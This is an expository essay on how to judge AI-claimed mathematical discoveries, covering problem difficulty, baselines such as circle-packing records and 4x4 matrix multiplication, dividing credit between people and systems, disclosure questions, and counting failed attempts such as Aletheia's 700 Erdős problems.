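These tests are easier than the Erdős problems because each check received a list of 20 to 400 papers that already included the source when there was one, so it never had to search the whole literature. The checks also used only abstracts, whereas the Bannais' remark was in the body of a paper. All the proposals were about AI research, and the same language model wrote the disguises and judged them. A judge can read any earlier paper that a check names and decide whether the result was already known, but still has to search the literature if the check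 finds nothing.

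## Judging how hard the problem was and what the result was compared with

A result can be correct and new without having been hard to get. Announcements usually cite the problem's age as evidence that it was hard, saying it had been open for 30, 50 or 80 years. But a problem can stay open for decades because nobody has worked on it.

In January 2026, just after GPT-5.2 Pro proved Erdős problem 728, Tao added a warning to his public record of AI work on these problems. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, he wrote that the problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones. If AI solves one of those after it has been open for 50 years, it most likely stayed open because nobody really tried to solve it. Tao estimated that the AI tools of the time could solve one or two percent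 of the open problems with little human help. He also noticed that solutions tended to be simpler when AI had done more of the work. This is partly a selection effect, because an automated system can work through a whole list and solve the neglected problems that have straightforward answers.

Adamczewski and Bloom agree that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure, and that mathematicians had forgotten them until Bloom's website made them popular. They make an exception for three famous problems, numbers 90, 146 and 183, which had attracted many papers and partial results.

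Better evidence of difficulty comes from people's earlier work on the problem and what they said about it. A judge can ask who tried the problem, what they tried and where they got stuck, whether anyone proved a weaker version that others then improved, and whether someone with no stake in the outcome offered a prize or called the problem hard before the solution appeared.

Some of this evidence exists for Problem 1196, which concerns primitive sets, or sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years before an amateur, Liam Price, gave it to GPT-5.4 Pro and got a proof of less than a page. Commenters cited by Nature said that earlier attempts had all begun by restating the problem in the language of probability, whereas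 the model kept to the original wording. Because the failed attempts shared a starting point, they are weaker evidence of difficulty than the same number of independent attempts would be.

### The unit distance conjecture

Erdős problem 90, the conjecture that OpenAI's model disproved in May 2026, has nearly every kind of evidence a judge could want that a problem was hard. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives its history. Erdős showed that n points have at most about n^(3/2) pairs at distance one, because two circles of radius 1 cross at no more than two points. Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3 in 1984, and nobody has lowered it since. Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982, and $500 by 1995. Noga Alon, who heard him lecture on the problem several times, believes that every mathematician in combinatorial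 geometry had thought about it.

Bloom had also included the problem in a list of his top ten Erdős problems on 16 April, five weeks before OpenAI's announcement. He wrote the list because AI's success with much easier Erdős problems had led some people to assume that all of them were trivial.

However, Bloom points out that most of the 80 years of effort went into proving the conjecture. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. The partial results fit this pattern, since they improved the upper bound while Erdős's 1946 construction stayed essentially unchanged. The long record of failure is therefore good evidence that the conjecture was hard to prove, as expected for a false statement, but much weaker evidence that a counterexample was hard to find.

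At least one strong mathematician had looked for a counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman tried to build one from number fields, which are number systems that extend the fractions by adding numbers such as √2 or i. The degree of a field measures how far it extends the fractions, and Tsimerman kept it bounded. He thought of letting it grow, but considered this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails, and he made no progress.

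Will Sawin explains why that route looked unpromising. The points in Erdős's grid have whole-number coordinates, so they correspond to the numbers a + bi with a and b whole, which belong to the field generated by i. The natural way to generalise this is to fix a richer field and take more and more points from it. Sawin calculated that this gives the same bound as Erdős's grid for every field, so there is no hint that changing fields could help. The model instead kept the size limit on the points fixed and let the degree of the field grow. The number of unit distances rises substantially only with this change.

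Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it, with an allowance for the time the expert would still need. For this proof, his first two hints are to look for a counterexample and to generalise the best known construction. Sawin added a third, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes involved small. He thought this hint would have helped a lot, though probably not enough to make the rest an exercise. A surprising hint should count for more, and few experts expected a counterexample. Gowers, who admits he is speculating wildly, still guesses that the full set of hints is fairly short, and that an expert would have needed many more to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of Erdős's related conjecture on distinct distances.

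Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who wrote the commentary would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's. But without the model's proof, nobody would have had a reason to bring them together. Tsimerman warns against hindsight in such judgments, since people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious. Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. This evidence suggests that the counterexample was hard to find, partly because the consensus was mistaken and partly because few people knew both fields, but that the argument itself was not especially deep.

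Experts' ratings also don't predict well what a model will find hard. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős because he thought a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them in the main test, and four other models resolved none. One of the two, number 74, is about networks that are almost two-colourable. Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that a certain extreme example existed. The model proved with an elementary argument that it does not, and succeeded in all six attempts. Yet 63 of the 68 conjectures remained unresolved after every attempt, including extra ones with larger budgets.

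### Packing 26 circles into a square

Many claimed discoveries are improvements on an existing record, and their difficulty depends on how good the old record was. The most popular test case for language-model program search is packing 26 circles into a unit square, which Lange and colleagues described as indisputably difficult in their Humies entry. In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) list the scores below for three search systems, the last of them their own.

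| Source of the packing | Sum of radii | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Best human solution | 2.634 | |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586276 | 0.071% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.63598283 | 0.0046% |
| ThetaEvolve | 2.63598308 | 0.00001% |

If the square were a metre wide, AlphaEvolve's gain would lengthen the average radius by about 0.07 millimetres, and ShinkaEvolve's would add less than 0.005 millimetres.

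Even these percentages look more precise than they are. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the source for the old human records lists only three decimal places. If that source's author dropped the remaining digits instead of rounding, the true record could have been almost 2.635, and AlphaEvolve's gain could have been as small as 0.03%.

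The scores also depend on the program that checks them. AlphaEvolve's checker allows no overlap, but the one used for ThetaEvolve lets circles overlap, or stick out of the square, by up to a millionth. A legal packing still passes this lenient check if every radius is made half a millionth longer, which adds 0.000013 to the sum. Any packing that passes the lenient check becomes legal if every radius is made a millionth shorter, which subtracts 0.000026. The tolerance therefore raises the best possible score by between 0.000013 and 0.000026.

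The tolerance could account for at most about a fifth of ShinkaEvolve's gain over AlphaEvolve, so that gain would survive even if ShinkaEvolve's score had used all of it. But the amount it could add is 50 to 100 times ThetaEvolve's lead over ShinkaEvolve, and Lange and colleagues' Humies entry also gives ShinkaEvolve's score as 2.63598325, which would put it ahead of ThetaEvolve, so the order of these two systems is not meaningful.

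Nobody knows how much the current records can be improved. The circles' total area cannot exceed the area of the square, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when the circles are all the same size. The sum therefore cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.877. This limit is 9% above the current records, but the true maximum must be lower because circles always leave gaps.

### What standard software can do

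Berthold and colleagues tested how well ordinary optimisation software does on such problems. They gave two general-purpose solvers, Xpress and SCIP, the rules that every circle must lie inside the square and that any two centres must be at least as far apart as the sum of the two radii. They wrote no search method of their own. A typical run had a little over four hours on a single processor core.

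The solvers matched the best known packings in almost all cases. For 32 circles they reached 2.93957, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. This 0.055% gain is nearly as large as AlphaEvolve's gain over the human result for 26 circles. Solvers also tend to return solutions that break the constraints slightly, within a set tolerance. Berthold and colleagues therefore tightened the constraints during the search and accepted only packings that passed a check with no tolerance, in standard computer arithmetic. Two of the five researchers work for FICO, which sells Xpress, but the packings are online for anyone to check.

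The AI systems' programs often call a general-purpose optimiser too. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, ran a search on the 26-circle problem ten times with a small open model, which tried 512 times per run to improve the best program so far. When they read the programs, they found that those arranging the circles in rows by hand never scored above about 0.89 of AlphaEvolve's result. Others started from a similar layout but called an optimiser from SciPy, a free scientific library, to adjust the centres and radii, and scored close to 1.

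Every run that finished above 0.99 used SciPy. One run spent 437 steps on hand-made layouts and got stuck at 0.82. At the next step the model called SciPy for the first time, and the score jumped to 0.98. ShinkaEvolve's instructions to its language models suggested SciPy's optimiser from the start, which may explain part of its efficiency on this problem.

Besides choosing SciPy, the language model has to write the constraints and find a good starting layout. An optimiser also isn't always the right choice. In another of the team's tasks, spreading 16 points as evenly as possible, the programs that called SciPy got stuck in poor arrangements, while a simple formula for two rings of points did better. A judge therefore has to make this comparison separately for each problem. Georgiev and colleagues concede that human experts could probably have matched some of AlphaEvolve's improvements with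 traditional methods. They see its advantage as scale, because setting up a new problem usually took them no more than a few hours.

### Ten records for $28

The website Packomania has collected the best known circle packings since 1998. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports improving ten Packomania records for between 101 and 114 circles, using a home computer and $27.72 of calls to Claude Fable 5.1. The gains were between 2.4% and 5.4%, dozens of times AlphaEvolve's gain at 26 circles, and Packomania accepted all ten.

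Sander's log shows that these records were weak. The system began with a simple solver for the model to improve, and this solver beat all ten records before any money had been spent on the model. The log's totals imply that the solver achieved about three quarters of the final gain. The model's later versions, which used ideas such as starting from a honeycomb pattern, added the rest. At 26 and 32 circles, where many groups had competed, the finished system equalled the records or came within a millionth of them but did not beat them.

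The old records already looked weak. Anyone with a packing of 101 circles can make one of 102 by putting a tiny circle in a gap, so the record should never fall as the number of circles rises. But Packomania's record was 5.164 for 101 circles and only 5.055 for 102. The records for 103, 105 and 106 circles were also below the one for 101, so adding a few tiny circles to the 101-circle packing would have beaten four of the ten. A large improvement may come from a powerful method or a poor baseline, and judges can tell which by running a standard method on the same problem.

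### Multiplying 4 by 4 matrices

The best-known claim for AlphaEvolve raises the different question of whether the result was compared with the right baseline. Multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications of their entries. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 by 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 by 2 matrix whose entries are 2 by 2 blocks, so using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, and presented it as the first improvement on Strassen's method in that setting.

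Critics pointed out that Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that also needs 48, and that Abraham Waksman had reduced the number to 46 in 1970. Winograd's method is based on an identity:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

Each entry of the product matrix is a sum of four terms, or two such pairs, so the 16 entries need 32 multiplications of the kind in brackets. The products a₁a₂ depend only on a row of the first matrix and the products b₁b₂ only on a column of the second, so each can be computed once and reused. There are eight of each, so the total is 32 + 8 + 8 = 48.

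Expanding the brackets shows that the identity holds only if b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂ and b₂b₁ equals b₁b₂. That is true of numbers but not of matrices, where the order of multiplication matters. Waksman's method has the same restriction. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods never swap the order, so they still work when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix, and can be used again on each block. A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix can be split into a 4 by 4 grid of blocks five times over, and using 48 multiplications instead of 49 each time saves about 10% of the multiplications in total. Winograd's and Waksman's methods work only at the last step, when the blocks are single numbers.

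So the criticism is right about a headline such as "the fewest multiplications for 4 by 4 matrices", which has been false since Waksman's paper. It doesn't apply to the claim Google DeepMind made, provided that "setting" refers to methods that can be repeated on blocks. The claim's restriction to complex numbers also matters, because in 2022 an earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, reached 47 multiplications for arithmetic with only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. Since 1979, theorists have also had methods that need fewer multiplications for extremely large matrices. The comparison with Strassen is fair, but it leaves out these other methods.

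### Higher records from an old technique

A result can beat a strong baseline by a large margin without containing a new idea, as the record for the rank of elliptic curves shows. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and mathematicians study the points on it whose coordinates are fractions. A line through two of these points usually meets the curve at a third. The rank is the number of independent points needed to generate all the others this way, leaving aside points that only ever lead to finitely many others.

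Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted searches had raised the record to at least 32 since August. The old record was a serious baseline because specialists had pushed it as far as they could, and it had risen by only one in the previous 20 years.

The searches, however, used the technique Elkies pioneered in 2006, which constructs a family of curves that all have many independent points and then looks through the family for curves with more. AI made that search much more productive, which is a real achievement, but the higher rank did not come from a new mathematical idea. The new curves also don't answer the main question of whether ranks have a limit, since a curve of rank 32 is compatible with either answer.

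The unit distance proof, by contrast, used existing theory in an approach that experts had considered and dropped. When a system sets a new record, a judge can ask a specialist whether someone with the older papers and more computing time would have matched it. If so, the result is good evidence of efficient search but weak evidence of originality.

### When a contest is a fair comparison

Researchers often run their systems on old contests and work out where they would have placed. This may be a less reliable baseline than a live contest against people who want to win. Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming*, did this with Hash Code, Google's former programming contest for teams of two to four. The tasks, such as arranging servers in a data centre, have no known perfect solution, so teams compete for the best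 score.

The researchers wrote a simple program for each task and used FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, to improve the part that rates each possible next step. The improved programs would have placed in the top 1% in all eight qualifying rounds from 2015 to 2022, and ahead of the best human team in five. Veličković and colleagues rightly present this as a study of collaboration, so it would be wrong to report that an AI system beat the best teams by itself.

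Teams also had only four hours, while the scores that beat the best teams came from searches without that limit. So the researchers reported results after two hours of search as well, assuming that people would need the other two to write the initial program. These results would still have qualified for the final in all but two of the years. This is the fairer comparison, although nobody timed how long people took to write the program. Hash Code allowed outside tools, so the method would have been within the rules.

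Solutions to these contests may also have been in the language model's training data. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain the results, because the model was never given the task descriptions and its programs improved gradually over at least 10 to 30 rounds of changes. They also tested the method on a variant of an AtCoder contest held in November 2024, after the model's release, and it did well there too. That test is better evidence against memorization than their argument is.

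The gap between a system's score and the best teams' scores is more informative than its percentile, because a high placing means little in a weak field. At Hash Code, a score of 0.6 of the winner's would have fallen below the 30th percentile in 2018 but reached the 90th in 2022, because the contest had by then attracted many inexperienced teams. The researchers' program for 2022 was above the 90th percentile even before it was improved.

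A contest is a fair comparison when the problems are new to everyone, the system has the same time limit as the people, the organisers score it by the same rules, strong contestants take part, and the system does the whole task that the ranking measures. The report should state any remaining differences in computing power. Lange and colleagues' Humies entry includes a comparison that fails several of these tests. They report that ShinkaEvolve improved another AI system's solution to an AtCoder contest enough to move it from fifth place to second, if someone had entered it. The contest was already over, so the people it would have overtaken had no chance to respond.

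## Dividing the credit between the system and the people

Sakana AI based its Humies entry for ShinkaEvolve on a contest that a team of six people had won, so judging the entry meant deciding how much of the result to credit to the system. Evolutionary computation has two measures for such cases, and they can lead to opposite conclusions.

Koza and his co-authors proposed the A/I ratio in 2003, where A is what the artificial system delivers and I is the human intelligence that people put into it. Koza argued for genetic programming on the grounds that its ratio is high, because a person supplies little and the run returns a lot. Moshe Sipper disagreed in his 2011 book *Evolved to Win*. He thought designers should give a machine as much human knowledge as they can and then ask what its output adds. In his notation, A − I should be at least a "meaningful epsilon", a gain that may be small but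 matters. His examples are a chip that holds 1–2% more transistors and a game player that is world champion because it is slightly better than its rivals.

Kannappan and colleagues, including Sipper, supported his position after studying the first decade of Humies winners. Many winners had combined evolution with existing knowledge, as the software-repair system did when it borrowed code from the program it was fixing. They concluded that a high A/I ratio is a poor guide to promising problems.

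Intelligence has no unit, so nobody can divide or subtract it, but each measure suggests a question to ask about a result. For the ratio, the question is what people supplied. They gave Koza's low-pass filter run a specification, a set of components, a simulator and instructions for growing a circuit from a single wire. None of this contained a filter design, and the run returned a working ladder, so the ratio is high. For Sipper's difference, the question is what engineers could build after the run that they couldn't build before. By this measure the run added nothing, because engineers already had Cauer's filters in the 1930s. If the run had started from Cauer's design and evolution had removed one component, the ratio would be lower, since most of the design would be Cauer's, but the difference would be larger, since manufacturers would save the price of a component on every circuit.

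The ratio helps in judging automation, because it concerns how much a system could do if people stepped back, while the difference helps in judging usefulness. The solver code that ShinkaEvolve improved for its contest team has a low ratio and a worthwhile difference.

Sipper also argues that if human knowledge makes a problem trivial, the problem was probably not hard to begin with. This is doubtful, because finding the knowledge may have been the hard part. Gowers thinks a fairly short set of hints would let an expert reconstruct the unit-distance proof, yet nobody put those hints together in 80 years.

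For a language model, it is also unclear what to count in I. If I includes the training data, the ratio is tiny for every result, because the data contain much of the published literature. If I excludes them, a model that repeats a known proof gets a high ratio. It seems best to count only what people supplied for the specific problem, and to consider the training data when checking whether the result was already known.

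### AM and the knowledge nobody counted

People undercounted I long before language models existed. In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote a program called AM. It started from about a hundred elementary concepts, such as sets and lists, and roughly 250 rules of thumb for deciding what to try next and what to treat as interesting. AM arrived at the counting numbers, multiplication and the primes, and conjectured that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way. It proved nothing, but it seemed to have rebuilt the beginnings of number theory from very little.

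In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published a critique of AM in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out discrepancies between the general account in Lenat's thesis and the details of the program. They also argued that some rules looked tailored to the discoveries they led to, which would mean that Lenat had supplied part of the answer himself.

Lenat and John Seely Brown gave their own explanation in the same journal that year. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a programming language built on lists and functions. Lisp is so close to elementary mathematics that a small change to one of these programs often gives another meaningful concept. As AM's concepts moved further from that starting point, its changes were useful less often and it stopped making progress. Much of the human contribution was therefore in the choice of language, though Lenat had not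 intended this. AlphaEvolve benefits in a similar way when it searches among short programs.

The nearest thing to AM's rules today is a harness, the software and written instructions that surround a language model. In Rethlas, the proving agent described earlier, people wrote instructions that tell the model to build toy examples, look for counterexamples and, when several plans fail, work out what the failures have in common. Liu reports that GPT-6 Astra needed many rounds of human guidance to prove the Manin constant conjecture, a question in number theory, but needed none inside Rethlas with OSVerify as referee. So some human help had moved from the conversation into the harness. Unlike the rules that Ritchie and Hanna criticised, these instructions are the same for every problem. Liu's group found that it could drop several components of an earlier harness when it designed one for stronger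 models.

### Erdős problem 728, step by step

GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's proof system Aristotle solved Erdős problem 728 in January 2026, and their solution shows where human work can go unnoticed even in a result that people call autonomous.

Problem 728 is about factorials, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. If a!b! divides n!, then a + b can exceed n by at most a fixed multiple of log n. The problem requires only that a!b! divide the larger number n!(a + b − n)!, and asks whether a + b can then exceed n by any chosen multiple of log n.

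People chose the problem. Erdős and three co-authors had studied questions of this kind, Bloom's website listed this one as open, and Kevin Barreto and Liam Price gave it to the models. Choosing well is a real contribution, because the same models would have failed on most problems on the list. This one suited them because methods for similar questions had already been published.

People also corrected the problem's statement. Tao explains that Erdős had misformulated it, and that users of the website had reconstructed the intended version only in the previous few months. The correction matters because a loose version has a trivial solution. If a may equal n, the condition is that n!b! divides n!b!, which is always true, so the intended question has to keep both a and b well below n. Tao thinks the late correction helps to explain why the literature contained no solution, so the problem's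 age is weak evidence of its difficulty.

The evaluator, by contrast, needed little work for this problem. Lean and its library took years of human labour, but they are used to check thousands of theorems. People contribute more in language-model program search, where someone usually writes a new scoring program for each task.

It is harder to tell how much help the models received during the run. Tao says that AI solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on an initial attempt. That feedback could have been a remark that the first proof missed the point, or it could have included the missing idea. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) lists the help that researchers typically gave Google's models. They broke a problem into smaller lemmas, pointed out a wrong constant or an invalid assumption, or supplied the strategy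 of the whole proof and left the model to fill in the details. All of these can be called "prompting", but a person who supplies the strategy has done much of the research.

Somebody also had to decide that the first attempt was not good enough and that a later one was. For 728 this was a small contribution, because Lean could confirm the final proof. A person deserves more credit for separating correct steps from wrong ones, as Ernest Ryu did in his work on the 1983 optimisation method.

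The written explanation came last, when *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) turned the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics. With a = m, b = m + k and n = 2m, the condition is that the number of ways to choose k things from m + k must divide the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. For m = 5 and k = 2, for example, 21 divides 252. By a theorem of Ernst Kummer, the exponent of a prime p in the second number is the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. A counting argument then shows that some values of m produce enough carries for every small prime at once, even when k is a large multiple of log m. Tao found AI's ability to write and rewrite such explanations quickly more interesting than the solution itself.

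Most of the mathematical work on problem 728 seems to have come from AI systems, but accounts differ on which one. Woodruff and colleagues say that Aristotle solved the problem "autonomously" and that GPT-5 played a crucial role in the proof strategy. Liu says that GPT-5.2 Pro produced the proofs of several Erdős problems and that Aristotle formalised them. Woodruff and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 paper on GPT-5 for their account, but that paper is older than the proof. They also count problem 333, a rediscovery, among the AI successes.

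Even the people who run the systems can divide the credit incorrectly. The paper *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) recounts how ChatGPT drafted a proof and Aristotle formalised it. The researchers later noticed a gap in the draft, because a rule that was supposed to send different inputs to different outputs did not always do so. This confused them because the formal proof was already complete. When they translated the Lean code back into prose, they found that Aristotle had replaced the rule with one that worked. Without that translation, they would have credited ChatGPT with the whole argument.

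### Reporting the hints

A general acknowledgement of AI help does little to show a judge who contributed what. *A negative answer to Erdős Problem #786* (2026) contains a typical one, which reports "substantial assistance from AI systems" from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the development of the proofs and the Lean formalisation. The author takes full responsibility for the content. This is honest, but it would fit equally well if the author had supplied every idea and had the models write them out, or had only pasted in the question.

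Przybocki, Mackey and colleagues (2026) do much better in *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs*. They studied networks in which no four points are all linked to one another and every group of t points has at least one link within it, but which lose this property if any single link is added or removed. In 1982 Charles Grinstead and Sam Roberts knew of four networks of this general kind and asked whether there were more.

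The researchers first used a SAT solver to find a small example, then asked ChatGPT-5.1 Pro to find examples for larger t, which it did with its own code. They then asked it to extract a general rule from the nine networks they now had. It tried several approaches, and the researchers told it that the pattern of distances between linked points seemed a more promising lead than the networks' spectral properties, which come from matrices that describe the links. It then found a formula that matched all nine networks. It could not prove that the formula always works, but a later model, ChatGPT-5.4 Pro, proved it with essentially no guidance. Gemini wrote the proof out in detail, Aristotle turned it into more than 1,000 lines of Lean on its second attempt, and the researchers edited the prose.

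Przybocki and colleagues describe their own part in the search as "minimal shepherding". They also report the hint they used to steer the model towards the right kind of pattern, so readers can judge whether it deserves more credit than that.

### Tao's trade-off

Tao's observation that solutions to Erdős problems were simpler when AI had done more of the work applied to novelty too. In January 2026 he described four points along the range:

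- An AI system works alone and finds a short proof, largely by a standard technique.
- An AI system improves an existing solution, for example by extending a partial answer to a full one.
- People and AI tools work closely together, with the AI supplying key calculations or steps, and reach something moderately complicated and new.
- People write a difficult research paper by mostly traditional means and use AI for code, numerical work, references or pictures.

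Problem 728 is close to the first description, and the Ramsey networks fit the third. Part of the pattern arises because people don't spend weeks working with a model on a problem it can solve in an afternoon.

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May broke the pattern. It was a major result and, by OpenAI's account, the model's own work. Liu notes that a few days later Anthropic reported a slightly weaker disproof, which its model Claude Mythos had found independently. This is evidence that such a result no longer depended on special help from one team. The evidence would be weaker if Claude Mythos's run came after OpenAI's announcement, because knowing that the conjecture is false was the first hint on Gowers's list.

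In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had raised a long-standing bound on the zeta function. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis satisfy it. Claude raised the figure to 67.2% by combining recent papers with one that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. The result belongs with the modest improvements in Tao's second group because of its method, but its subject was the most famous in number theory.

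Any given model may still need more help with harder problems, which is a weaker version of the trade-off. FrontierMath Erdős supports this, since every unaided attempt failed on 63 of its 68 conjectures. But Liu reports that GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, already a theorem, when an expert guided it. The same model found one in 20 hours when a harness called Pharos ran it without human help. Expert hints can evidently help less than a better-organised search. A judge in late 2026 therefore can't assume that people were heavily involved in a difficult result, or that a result produced autonomously was easy.

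### Two results from the end of 2026

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which several independent proof checkers accepted, came with an unusually personal account of who did what. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the letter in which Alpöge announced the proof.

Alpöge chose the problem, which he had planned to work on since he was a student. He writes that he had the two of them combine two quite different ideas from a simpler "toy" setting and guided them to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Then, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His main example concerns an older argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, which proves an analogue of the hypothesis using functions that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros,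 and Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate them with a chain of theta lifts, operations that convert one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For sums over numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X links, which Alpöge thought would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

By this account, a person supplied the direction and the model supplied most of the technical work, including at least one idea that surprised an expert. The account is limited as evidence because Alpöge works for Anthropic, and he admits that he has little mastery of some of the theory the proof relies on and that he announced the result before he had absorbed the surrounding mathematics. Claude compiled the timeline in the letter, which starts on 6 October with an OpenAI result related to Stepanov's method and ends on 16 November. Alpöge warns that he is only paraphrasing Claude's summary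 for the parts where Claude was the expert, so his account is much more reliable on his own steps than on Claude's. Nobody has published an attempt in which Claude worked on the hypothesis without him, so we don't know whether his guidance was essential.

The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. On 2 December Anthropic released a five-page paper with a counterexample, signed "Claude, Anthropic". According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, the paper's closing note says that an internal research model found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the presentation. Go Check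 Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) confirms that the formal theorem, written in Lean, concerns Hilbert spaces, where the question was open, and that three checkers accept it.

Although the signature suggests that Claude worked alone, it read a construction from an October result by OpenAI on 5 November, while working on the proof. That result concerned hyperinvariant subspaces, which must be invariant under every operator that commutes with the given one. A counterexample to the hyperinvariant version is easier to build, because its operator may still have ordinary invariant subspaces. Both constructions assemble an operator from blocks. OpenAI's keeps the blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator, while Claude's links copies of the same block through small perturbations. That linking is the new step,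 and a fair credit line would also name OpenAI's construction, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that the paper does.

Both results add a great deal to what mathematicians knew, so they do equally well by Sipper's measure, but they differ in A/I ratio. If the closing note is complete, people contributed much less to the counterexample than Alpöge did to the Riemann proof, so the counterexample, though less famous, is better evidence about automation. But a judge can't tell from the credit line who set the problem, how Claude came to read OpenAI's construction, or whether anyone steered the work in the nine days that followed. Alpöge's letter, though enthusiastic, is more informative about the human part.

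Since the announcements, people have also contributed to both results by explaining them. Cătălin Badea has published a step-by-step explanation of the counterexample, and Rubinstein has written a guide to the Riemann proof, though with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. Liu argues that people who understand and explain an AI-assisted proof contribute more to human understanding than those who used the tools to obtain it, and far more than those who built the tools. But a forecaster who wants to know what a system can do unaided should not count later explanations.

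### A disclosure form

Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, separate who performs a piece of scientific work from who has the authority to act on it. They add that a person's approval means little unless that person can inspect the evidence and overrule the system, and that whoever controls which options reach the decision-maker can shape the decision without any formal say in it. For example, a model that shows a researcher three ideas out of a hundred has influenced the choice, even if the researcher makes it.

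A good disclosure is specific enough for the log to contradict it. In its report on formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic states that the team's part during the run was limited to a few remarks about priorities and some encouragement. The only Lean code that people wrote was the single line that states the theorem, and none of the mathematics came from them. A judge can ask authors for the same precision with these questions:

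1. Who chose the problem, and did they have a reason to think this system could solve it?
2. Who wrote the exact statement, and did anyone change it after seeing an answer from the system?
3. What did people prepare for this problem in particular, including starting solutions, code, reading lists and the evaluator?
4. What did the system read during the run, and on what dates?
5. What did people tell the system during the run? Attach the messages, or sort them into encouragement, priorities, reported errors and ideas.
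6. Who decided which outputs to pursue and which to drop, and who or what had narrowed the choice beforehand?
7. Which person or system corrected the result, formalised it and wrote it up?
8. Which named people can explain the argument without the system's help, and who takes responsibility for it?
9. Has anyone repeated the run without the human help listed above, and what happened?

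## Counting the failures and the cost

People who announce an AI discovery usually describe the run that worked. How much that run shows about the system depends on how many attempts were made. Suppose a company announces that its model has solved ten open problems. The announcement would read the same whether the model had tried ten problems or 10,000, but a reader should expect very different results on the next 20 similar problems.

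| Problems tried | Solved | Success rate | Chance of solving at least one of the next 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% | Near certain |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 2% |

Running a model many times on each problem can also hide failures. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem in one run has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 runs. A company that ran such a model 50 times on each of ten problems could truthfully report nine or ten solved, while a customer who ran it once on each would most likely get no solutions.

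Collecting more announcements doesn't help, because they all leave out the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao on this point: "Successes are announced and failures are not." *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of papers that report AI solutions to open problems, treats its sample as evidence about the kinds of claims people make rather than a count of problems solved.

### Google DeepMind's 700 problems

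Google DeepMind published the failures of its agent Aletheia, which tried 700 Erdős problems in one week of December 2025. Feng and colleagues reported how many answers remained after each stage of checking, and they displayed these figures prominently on Tao's advice.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker passed as possibly correct | 212 |
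| Answers that mathematicians could definitely grade | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Answers that seemed new when the paper appeared | 5 |
| Answers that still seemed new after a reader's correction | 4 |

The other 137 graded answers were fundamentally flawed, although Aletheia's checker had passed them. Another 50 were valid answers to questions Erdős had not meant to ask, often trivial ones. Sometimes the website or Erdős himself had misstated the problem. More often Aletheia misinterpreted a technical term because nobody had given it the website's list of conventions.

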